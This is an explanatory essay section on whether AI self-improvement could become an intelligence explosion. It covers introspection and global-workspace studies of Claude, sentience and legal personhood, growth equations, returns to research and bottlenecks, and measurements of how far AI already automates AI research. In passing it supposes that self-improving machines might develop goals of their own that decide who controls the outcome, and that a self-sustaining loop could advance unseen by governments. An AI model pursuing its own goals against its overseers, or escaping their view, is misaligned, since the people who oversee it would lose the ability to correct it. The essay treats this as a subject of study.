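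Such tests need careful scoring. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives no credit to a model that denies having an injected thought but mentions its "usual thoughts" about the right word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) tells the model that injections happen in half the trials and asks it to answer 1 or 2. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a correct yes is weak evidence of detection unless the model can also name the injected concept.

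Anthropic made a larger claim in July 2026. According to global workspace theory, the brain does most of its processing unconsciously, but a small part is available to the whole system for reporting, planning and reasoning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Claude. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how strongly each internal activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). This picks out the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", which together are called J-space. By Bownds's account, J-space has all five of the workspace properties that the team looked for.

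Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a response from two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) say they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey while his team was revising the report, partly in response to those questions. The exchange probably improved the paper, but it was not an independent replication.

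A workspace would explain which information a model can report and reason with. Whether such a model also feels anything depends on whether a workspace is all there is to consciousness, and theories of consciousness disagree about that. Suleyman repeats the neuroscientist Anil Seth's point that simulating a storm does not make it rain inside the computer. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model and concludes that the result does not show whether the model has subjective experience.

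Dennett set a more demanding standard in his debate with Chalmers. He said that human consciousness differs from animal sentience because people can examine their own inner states, then examine that examination, and so on indefinitely. Lindsey's models manage the first step only about a fifth of the time, but no machine of the 1960s could do it at all. ELIZA seemed understanding but had no information about its own states. Sterling's comparison is therefore out of date for functional self-awareness, though nobody can say whether it still holds for sentience.

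### Whether a singularity needs self-awareness

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces Good's argument to three premises: people will build AI at least as intelligent as an average person; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any person; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last premise relies on Good's reasoning about an intelligence explosion. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and points out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

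Since none of the premises mentions experience, a lack of sentience is no objection to them. Naam's argument could still enter through a qualification. Chalmers claims only that these things will happen "absent defeaters", and one of his defeaters is disinclination, meaning that people might decide not to go ahead. But they would have to be disinclined to build machines that are good at AI research, and companies are spending heavily on those. (Naam has a separate argument, about diminishing returns, that would apply even if companies were eager.)

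Perhaps high ability requires sentience. Stuart Russell sent Dennett a similar question for the 2019 debate, asking whether consciousness would necessarily creep in as programs became more competent. Dennett replied that very intelligent systems could do without it. If he was right, companies can have Good's loop without a sentient machine; otherwise, companies that pursue the ability will get sentience too, even if they don't want it. The incentive argument fails either way, unless sentience creates moral and legal problems serious enough to make companies give up the ability as well.

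Functional self-awareness is somewhat more relevant, because a system that improves itself needs to know how it works. It can learn this as human engineers do, though, by reading its code and training records or by experimenting on a copy. Lindsey would not count this as introspection, but it would be enough to design a successor. The self-improvement loop also needs a goal, which the company supplies. If the machines developed other goals, that might determine who controlled the outcome, but machines that did exactly as they were told could run the loop equally well.

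Naam noticed a looser use of the word "singularity" becoming popular, in which it means the arrival of digital minds. Only this use requires machines to be sentient. Naam called such minds "a big deal" but thought "singularity" was too strong a word for them.

### How law and industry have responded

Lawmakers have mostly discouraged companies from making AI seem to have a mind. China's December 2025 draft rules on human-like AI services would have required providers to tell users they were talking to a machine and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. As the deadline approached, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to switch off customised agents with human-like personalities, according to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026). California has had a milder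 law since January 2026. It requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to remind users they know to be children of this every three hours.

Companies disagree about how to treat their models. Francesca Rossi of IBM says AI is "just an assistant, or an agent" and not like a human being. Anthropic started a research programme on model welfare in April 2025 because it considered the moral status of its models an open question. That August, it gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. In November, it promised to keep the files of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Suleyman calls the idea of model welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous" because he sees no evidence that models have minds and thinks the idea encourages people to believe they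 do.

Anthropic's measures require little sacrifice, since storing a model costs very little and most customers will never have a conversation cut short. Still, they count against Naam's prediction that investors would avoid such questions, because Anthropic raised them in public and investors still backed it. The prediction would face a harder test if a company had to give up something valuable for a model's sake.

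Several American states have tried to settle in advance whether AI can be a legal person. Idaho barred AI from legal personhood in 2022. Utah followed in 2024 with a law that also rules out personhood for bodies of water, plants and the weather. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would forbid AI systems to marry, own property or run a company. It would also declare them "nonsentient", though a law cannot determine whether a machine is sentient.

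Bryson would probably welcome rules that keep responsibility with people. Such rules also weaken the incentive argument, because a company has less to fear from creating a sentient machine if the machine can never sue. Naam expected research to slow once people had to ask whether they could experiment on a model or switch it off. Good's loop depends on doing both to many copies, so a law that denies the copies legal standing removes one of the few objections that could have stopped the loop.

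## Growth models: when self-improvement runs away and when it fades

AI systems that design their successors might improve faster and faster, settle into a steady pace, or slow almost to a stop. The outcome depends on how much each improvement helps find the next one, and on how much harder the next one is to find. Economists and philosophers have described both effects with fairly simple equations, but nobody knows the inputs with any precision.

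### The speed explosion

Good's loop makes machines more intelligent. Chalmers distinguishes it from a "speed explosion", in which machines merely get faster, and traces that idea to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI systems as able as human engineers design computer chips, and that doubling the chips' speed takes two years of an engineer's thinking. The first doubling takes two years. The AI systems then run on the new chips and do two years' thinking in one, so the next doubling takes a year, the one after that six months, and so on:

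$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4$$

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. If each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within those four years.

Chalmers does not expect anything to become infinite, because physics limits how fast a computer can run. He thinks speed and intelligence could still go far beyond human levels, since human brains are probably nowhere near those limits. But practical delays would stop the doubling times from shrinking on schedule much earlier. A factory would have to make the new chips in a day and a half for the tenth doubling and in two minutes for the twentieth. If each generation instead needs at least two months for manufacturing or training, however fast its designers think, the doubling time approaches two months. Speed then grows 64-fold a year, which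 is extremely fast but only exponential.

### Runaway, steady and fading growth

Let $A$ be the level of some technology, such as the speed of a chip or the efficiency of AI software. Suppose that its rate of improvement depends on its own level:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{1+\varepsilon}$$

The left side is the improvement per year, $c$ sets the overall pace, and $\varepsilon$ determines whether the percentage growth rate rises or falls as $A$ grows. Dividing both sides by $A^{1+\varepsilon}$ and integrating from a starting level $A_0$ gives

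$$A(t) = \left(A_0^{-\varepsilon} - \varepsilon c t\right)^{-1/\varepsilon}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the bracket shrinks until it reaches zero, and $A$ becomes infinite at

$$t = \frac{1}{\varepsilon\, c\, A_0^{\varepsilon}}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the original equation gives ordinary exponential growth. If $\varepsilon$ is below zero, the bracket keeps growing, so the technology improves for ever, although each doubling takes longer than the one before. Chalmers's speed explosion has $\varepsilon = 1$. The table shows other values, assuming the first doubling always takes two years.

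| $\varepsilon$ | Each doubling, compared with the last | Years to grow about 1,000-fold | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Half as long | 4.0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 29% shorter | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 0.1 | 7% shorter | 15 | 30 |
| 0 | The same | 20 | Never |
| −0.1 | 7% longer | 28 | Never |
| −0.5 | 41% longer | 150 | Never |

The technology grows a thousandfold in 15 years when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and in 28 years when it is −0.1, although only the first case ever reaches infinity. For Vinge's threshold, where machines pass human ability, the sign of $\varepsilon$ therefore matters less than whether it is far below zero.

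There is also no reason for $\varepsilon$ to stay constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, uses the term "self-sustaining acceleration" for growth that speeds up without an increase in outside inputs, such as staff and chips. The paper points out that this could happen for a while and then stop.

### Naam's shrinking gains

Naam thinks the gains would shrink, because the difficulty of interesting problems usually grows much faster than their size. Chemists have simulated molecules on computers since the 1950s, and a dollar now buys trillions of times more computing power, but they still cannot calculate the exact behaviour of anything with more than a few electrons. Even the fastest approximate methods need four times the work for a system twice the size. Naam asks what would happen if designing a machine twice as intelligent also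 took four times the work.

Suppose a team builds an AI that is twice as intelligent as the whole team. It can do twice as much design work, but that buys only $\sqrt{2}$ times as much intelligence, a gain of 41 per cent. Its successor gains 19 per cent, the next machine 9 per cent, and so on. Multiplied together, all the gains come to

$$2^{1/2} \times 2^{1/4} \times 2^{1/8} \times \dots = 2^{\,1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots} = 2$$

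However many generations follow, none is more than twice as intelligent as the first AI.

The same method works for other degrees of difficulty. It helps to count gains in doublings, so that 41 per cent is half a doubling. If the first gain is $g$ doublings and each later gain is $r$ times the one before, the total is

$$g + gr + gr^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

as long as $r$ is below 1. Naam's example has $r = 0.5$. With the same first gain of 41 per cent, an $r$ of 0.9 gives a total of five doublings, or 32-fold, and an $r$ of 0.95 gives ten doublings, or about 1,000-fold. If $r$ is 1 or more, the gains never shrink and the total has no limit. So Naam is right that the loop fades unless the difficulty of design is close to proportional to the intelligence of the result, but a loop that fades slowly could still change a great deal first.

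Naam offers the quadratic rule as an analogy, without evidence that designing AI follows it. He also assumes that every machine works for the same amount of time and that none builds on earlier work. If research accumulates instead, intelligence has no ceiling even under his quadratic rule. Let $W$ be all the work done so far, and let intelligence $A$ be proportional to $\sqrt{W}$. Because work accumulates at a rate proportional to $A$, intelligence then rises by the same amount every year, so it keeps growing past a doubling but does not run away.

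His more concrete example is Intel, which he describes as an intelligence greater than any person. It uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processors to design better processors, which help to design the next ones. The result was Moore's law, with a roughly constant doubling time. This shows that a feedback loop need not run away, but better processors never gave Intel more engineers. If AI did the engineering, better processors would add engineers, because the same number of chips could run more copies of the AI.

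### Returns to research

Economists have long studied shrinking gains under the heading of ideas getting harder to find. The philosopher David Thorstad gives several examples in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than forty approved American drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in rich countries rose by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. The productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because the industry kept putting more people and money into research.

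This sounds fatal for a runaway, but what matters is how fast ideas get harder to find. Returns to research, $r$, is the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles. (It plays the same part as $r$ in the calculation above.) Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the research it can do on the same chips. If the technology is proportional to $W^r$ and work accumulates in proportion to the technology, then

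$$\varepsilon = 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

Growth therefore runs away if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

Thorstad's semiconductor figures imply a very high $r$. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Research effort had to grow 18-fold, or about four doublings, to keep up that pace. Five doublings of the technology for each doubling of research gives an $r$ of about 5. Ideas did get much harder to find, but progress would still have accelerated if better chips had automatically led to more chip research and factories had kept up. The drug figures imply the opposite, so we can't predict what will happen to AI just from the general rule that ideas get harder to find.

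For AI software, the simplest estimate of $r$ divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures effort by the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts $r$ above 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also counts the compute used for experiments. Staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and total chips about 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that effort tripled annually. It assumes the same growth for algorithmic efficiency, which makes $r$ exactly 1.

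The paper also collects other estimates of algorithmic progress, which fall on both sides of that point. The table divides each estimate by the same threefold growth in effort. Its last column assumes that AI has taken over all the research and that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much work.

| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | $r$ | Each doubling of efficiency, compared with the last |
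|---|---|---|---|
| Main stage of training, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 3.3 times as long |
| Main stage of training, frontier models | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 15% longer |
| Main stage of training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | The same |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 8% shorter |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 30% shorter |

The measure of effort matters just as much. If algorithms improved threefold and effort only doubled, $r$ would be 1.6. But if effort has lately grown faster than threefold, $r$ would be lower unless progress has sped up to match. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

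Estimates of $r$ also depend on the statistical method. *Rebooting the singularity*, a defence of the singularity hypothesis by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, took estimates of $r$ for other kinds of software from a 2024 survey. A reader noticed that the draft gave 1.51 for linear programming, a long-established kind of optimisation software, where the survey's median was 1.08. The reply was that the draft should have used the survey's simpler calculations, since the more complex ones depended more on the choice of model. So even for software with a long record, a reasonable choice of method can move $r$ from clearly above 1 to close to 1.

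### Whether copies count as researchers

All these calculations treat a copy of an AI model as another researcher. The same reader of *Rebooting the singularity* objected that two copies share the same ideas and blind spots, whereas two people have different training and backgrounds, and that a company staffed entirely by copies of one person would be "a literal groupthink factory". The reply compared the copies to clones of a talented engineer called Ava, who would start out identical but could retrain and develop their own ideas. A company that hired ordinary people instead would have to accept weaker candidates as it grew. Each argument is probably right for some range of copy numbers. Ten Avas working on ten problems would do about ten times as much as one, but it is much harder to believe that a million Avas would do a million times as much.

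*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* raises a related objection, that more researchers may not always make up for lower ability. The paper finds it implausible that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. It therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Better efficiency is like adding more automated researchers, which does not help with a task that none of them can do.

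Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another problem, the speed at which the research workforce grows. The usual models base the strength of the loop on data from decades when the workforce grew gradually and people had time to read and build on one another's results. If the workforce grew a thousandfold in a month, most of the new researchers would have to work in parallel with what they already knew, and the historical value of $r$ might be much too high for them.

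### Bottlenecks

Research needs several inputs at once, and abundance in one may not make up for a shortage of another. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that research output $Y$ depends equally on computing $X$ and human work $L$:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

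Both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. Computing then grows 1,000-fold while human work stays the same. (When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $Y = \sqrt{XL}$.)

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after computing grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 266 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 |

With an elasticity $\sigma$ of 0.2, a thousand times more computing raises output by 19 per cent, and a million times more adds almost nothing further. Whenever $\sigma$ is below 1, the scarce input limits how far output can rise.

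In AI research, the scarce input could be human judgement, or it could be compute for experiments if a million AI researchers had to queue for the same chips. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers and experimental compute can replace each other by studying how companies responded when the relative cost of the two changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. The paper suggests that companies could randomly vary how much staff and compute each research team gets and compare what the teams achieve. A much cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

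Compute for training could also run short. If past improvements in algorithms helped largely because training runs kept growing, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, a self-improvement loop running on a fixed number of chips might gain much less from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counters that researchers with growing budgets had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale, and little reason to look for methods that make better use of small budgets. An AI system told to improve itself on fixed hardware might find methods of the second kind. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that many of them exist.

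The paper also describes a software bottleneck much like Amdahl's law. If training has two necessary steps that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them 1,000 times more efficient, overall efficiency does not quite double. Some steps also have little room for improvement. If a program already runs at half of a chip's peak speed, that speed can at most double. With these limits, growth would speed up temporarily and look like a runaway until it slowed.

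AI agents may already have met something like this. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare them to robots that help pick apples but can reach only the low ones. In a later experiment by METR, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that they found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and the returns to spending on them fell much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run on one task that experts had already worked on for a long time, so newer problems might have more easy improvements left.

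### Loops that reinforce one another

Even if software research cannot sustain runaway growth by itself, it might do so together with other research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models the economy as a network in which progress in one industry helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these two effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

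*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a simple form of the condition for a network of two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.8 per cent and chip research by 0.3 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.5 per cent and software research by 0.4 per cent. Either technology would fade alone, because 0.8 and 0.5 are both below 1. Each has a shortfall, of 0.2 and 0.5, and the pair accelerates if the product of the shortfalls is smaller than the product of the cross-effects:

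$$0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10 \;<\; 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$$

So the two together run away, if only just. With a cross-effect of 0.2 instead of 0.3, they would fade.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues fitted a simulation to trends in AI progress. When AI takes over all software research but only 5 per cent of research elsewhere, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This is consistent with the example of computing and human work, where output hit a ceiling only because human work stayed fixed. But the simulation assumes the hardest step, the full automation of software research, which no company has yet achieved. It shows how little automation the rest of the economy might need after that step, if the trends hold.

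In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Davidson's colleagues at Forethought estimate the chance that each of three loops would sustain acceleration by itself, assuming AI has automated the work. They give software 50 per cent, chip technology 65 per cent and chip production 80 per cent, though these rough odds are based on judgement rather than measurement. The loops that seem most likely to run away are also the slowest, since they depend on factories.

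*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and the paper defines a similar number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement grow from one cycle to the next if this number is above 1 and die away if it is below 1. The threshold isn't tied to a particular level of ability, so a feedback loop could cross it long before machines match people at everything. Companies that learn from one another could also cross it jointly even if each would stay below 1 alone, so a regulator who examined one company at a time might miss the acceleration.

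Runaway progress in AI research would not necessarily cause runaway growth in the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economic models, conclude that machines able to do all production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most jobs need. AI might advance quickly in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, without producing what Nordhaus would call an economic singularity.

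### Whether the loop is strong enough now

The same paper estimates how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, and multiplies three numbers that must come to more than 1:

$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{extra research effort per point} \times \text{points from better algorithms} > 1$$

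The first number is 1, as above. The last is about 6.5, based on how ability has risen with training compute. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With returns to research of 1, finding the next doubling equally fast takes twice the research effort. To keep up that pace, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which is roughly 15 per cent per point.

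The real figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent per point, and the economists think the staff's estimate was probably much too high. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make research nearly 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

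This is the best attempt so far to test for a runaway, but the result depends heavily on the returns to research, $r$. If algorithms have improved tenfold a year, $r$ is 2.1, and a fourfold gain in productivity would be more than enough for a runaway. If they have improved only twofold a year, the same productivity gain would be too small. The calculation also pairs Opus 4.8's score with a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

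A more basic weakness is that 9 per cent is an average. The paper notes that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point is probably worth more than the average one. It concludes that a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun but could do so in the near future. The claim that it has not begun depends on the quality of the survey, while the forecast is based mostly on how quickly the numbers are changing.

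### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad argues that defenders of a runaway have to prove their case and have not done so, though he does not claim that a runaway is impossible. He takes the singularity hypothesis to mean that self-improving machines will keep accelerating until they are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Many quantities grow rapidly for a while and then slow down. World population grew exponentially or even hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, but the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites shows it leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. So besides showing that growth is fast today, defenders must give reasons to expect it to continue across all those orders of magnitude.

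He thinks the two best-known philosophical defences don't give such reasons. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he thinks Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design intelligent machines. Chalmers assumes that a machine somewhat more intelligent than its designers can make a successor that improves on it by a similar margin. In Naam's calculation, each machine is more intelligent than its designer but by a shrinking margin, and the series never gets past a doubling of intelligence.

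The other defence is by Bostrom, who argued that effort to improve AI would grow while improvement got easier. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. As evidence that improvement gets easier, he suggested that machines' intelligence had been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad answers, according to an online *Summary* of his paper, that fifty years of enormous hardware improvements have produced much smaller gains in intelligence, so improvement has been getting harder. Bostrom's inference from steady doublings also requires the effort behind them to have stayed constant, but in computing it grew enormously.

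*Rebooting the singularity* replies partly by defending a weak version of the hypothesis, which it argues is much easier to support than the strong one and nearly as worrying for anyone concerned with safety. Thorstad's own figures help support this. He mentions that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold, which he treats as too slow for an intelligence explosion. That may be too slow for Bostrom's, but it would satisfy Vinge and leave governments little time to adjust.

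*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) responds differently to the worry about burden of proof. It accepts that earlier technologies also had feedback loops and that shortages of compute and data may slow the one in AI research. But it recommends that governments first find out how far companies have automated their research. If the loop could become self-sustaining without visibly changing what the models can do for customers, governments that waited for proof would find out late.

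Thorstad's objection about intelligence and hardware is harder to answer. A machine that runs 1,000 times more efficiently is not 1,000 times more intelligent in any obvious sense. On the Epoch index, that gain would add about 45 points, nearly three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. If each point raises a laboratory's research effort by 9 per cent, 45 points would multiply it by about 50. With returns to research of 1, that would not be enough to keep up the pace of improvement, because the next doubling of efficiency would need about 1,000 times the original effort.

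## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The growth models depend on how much faster AI companies make progress because they use their own models, a figure only they can supply. Measurements of this speed-up are the most direct evidence about an intelligence explosion because they concern Good's loop itself, not the hardware or money it would need. The published figures are easy to misread because they measure four different things: the share of a company's code that AI writes, the share of its research that AI leads, the speed-up on a single task, and the speed-up of its overall progress. Only the last shows how strong the loop is.

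As a hypothetical example, suppose a research project takes twelve months. The staff spend six months waiting for experiments to run, four deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and two writing code. AI then takes over writing 90 per cent of the code, which makes coding four times as fast and cuts it from two months to half a month. The company could truthfully say that AI leads up to a third of the work its staff used to do. But the project still takes 10.5 months, so progress is only 14 per cent faster.

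### Who writes the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 per cent figure is probably conservative, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically.

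The share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of productivity. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce "lots of very low value code".

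One of Anthropic's own examples shows why it is difficult to measure how much AI speeds up research. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists this among jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. If the fixes were not worth four years of an engineer's time, counting them as four years of progress would greatly overstate the speedup.

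The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported avoids this problem. In March 2026 the company asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was fourfold. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but people may be no better at judging how much the tools help.

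### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a more direct measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does it without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while the AI does most of the task, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. At AL5, the AI would also find the problem, decide what to do about it and put the solution into use, according to Mint.

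Claude reached AL4 for 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from Slack messages and other records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work, and that other companies have no standard method to follow.

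The rise from 1 to 26 per cent may reflect only a modest improvement in the models, if many tasks were already just short of AL4 in February. The step to AL5 could take much longer, because it removes the supervisor. The index also doesn't measure time saved, so a task could count as AI-led even if it gets done no sooner.

Human supervision matters most if people still make better decisions than the models. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64 per cent.

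However, Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher chose badly. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. Assuming every good or bad decision mattered equally, always following the model would improve results only if researchers chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time. The models have clearly improved at this kind of judgement, but these results don't justify leaving the decisions to them.

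OpenAI made a similar claim about its own work on 6 September, when it announced, based on its own measurements, that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that OpenAI says its systems now do such tasks routinely. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

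An independent test produced less favorable results. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and researchers may judge competing answers to their own questions harshly. Still, the result fits Anthropic's description of Claude as strong at carrying out experiments and weaker at choosing them. An automated system has had a paper accepted at a conference workshop, though workshops can have lower standards than the main conference.

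### Speed-ups on single tasks

The most striking results come from single tasks. Anthropic asks each model it releases to make code that trains a small AI system run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

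This is a fair comparison between models, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and real training code has much less room for improvement. If a run already uses 35 per cent of its chips' peak speed, using those chips more efficiently can't make the same calculations even three times as fast.

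Claude agents spent a combined 800 hours on a safety problem: whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored them on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97 per cent of the gap, compared with about 23 per cent for two human researchers working for a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

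Both tasks had a fixed score, so the agents could try something, check the result and try again. Much research has no such score. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can solve in hours or days. Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's chart of performance on its real research tasks as flat, although the company's models have kept improving on public tests. The chart could look flat even if the models were making partial progress on tasks they still fail. But if Naam is right, better scores on public tests are a poor guide to how much the models help with research.

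### The mathematical results

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). The same model was behind the company's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. These proofs are strong evidence that the conclusions follow, though people still need to check that each formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. The other manuscripts are less certain, and OpenAI says they could contain errors.

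The Next Web reports that the collection includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to prime numbers, and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. These results and the claim about fluids don't make AI cheaper to build. They may show that the model could also help with theoretical problems in AI research, but that is a different kind of evidence from a faster training run.

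Even a better way to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), which is the main calculation in training, might have little practical effect. The ordinary method needs $n^3$ multiplications for two $n$-by-$n$ tables. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method needs about $n^{2.81}$ multiplications when applied repeatedly to larger tables. Mathematicians have since reduced the exponent to about 2.37, but the methods with the lowest exponents save work only on tables far too large for any real computer.

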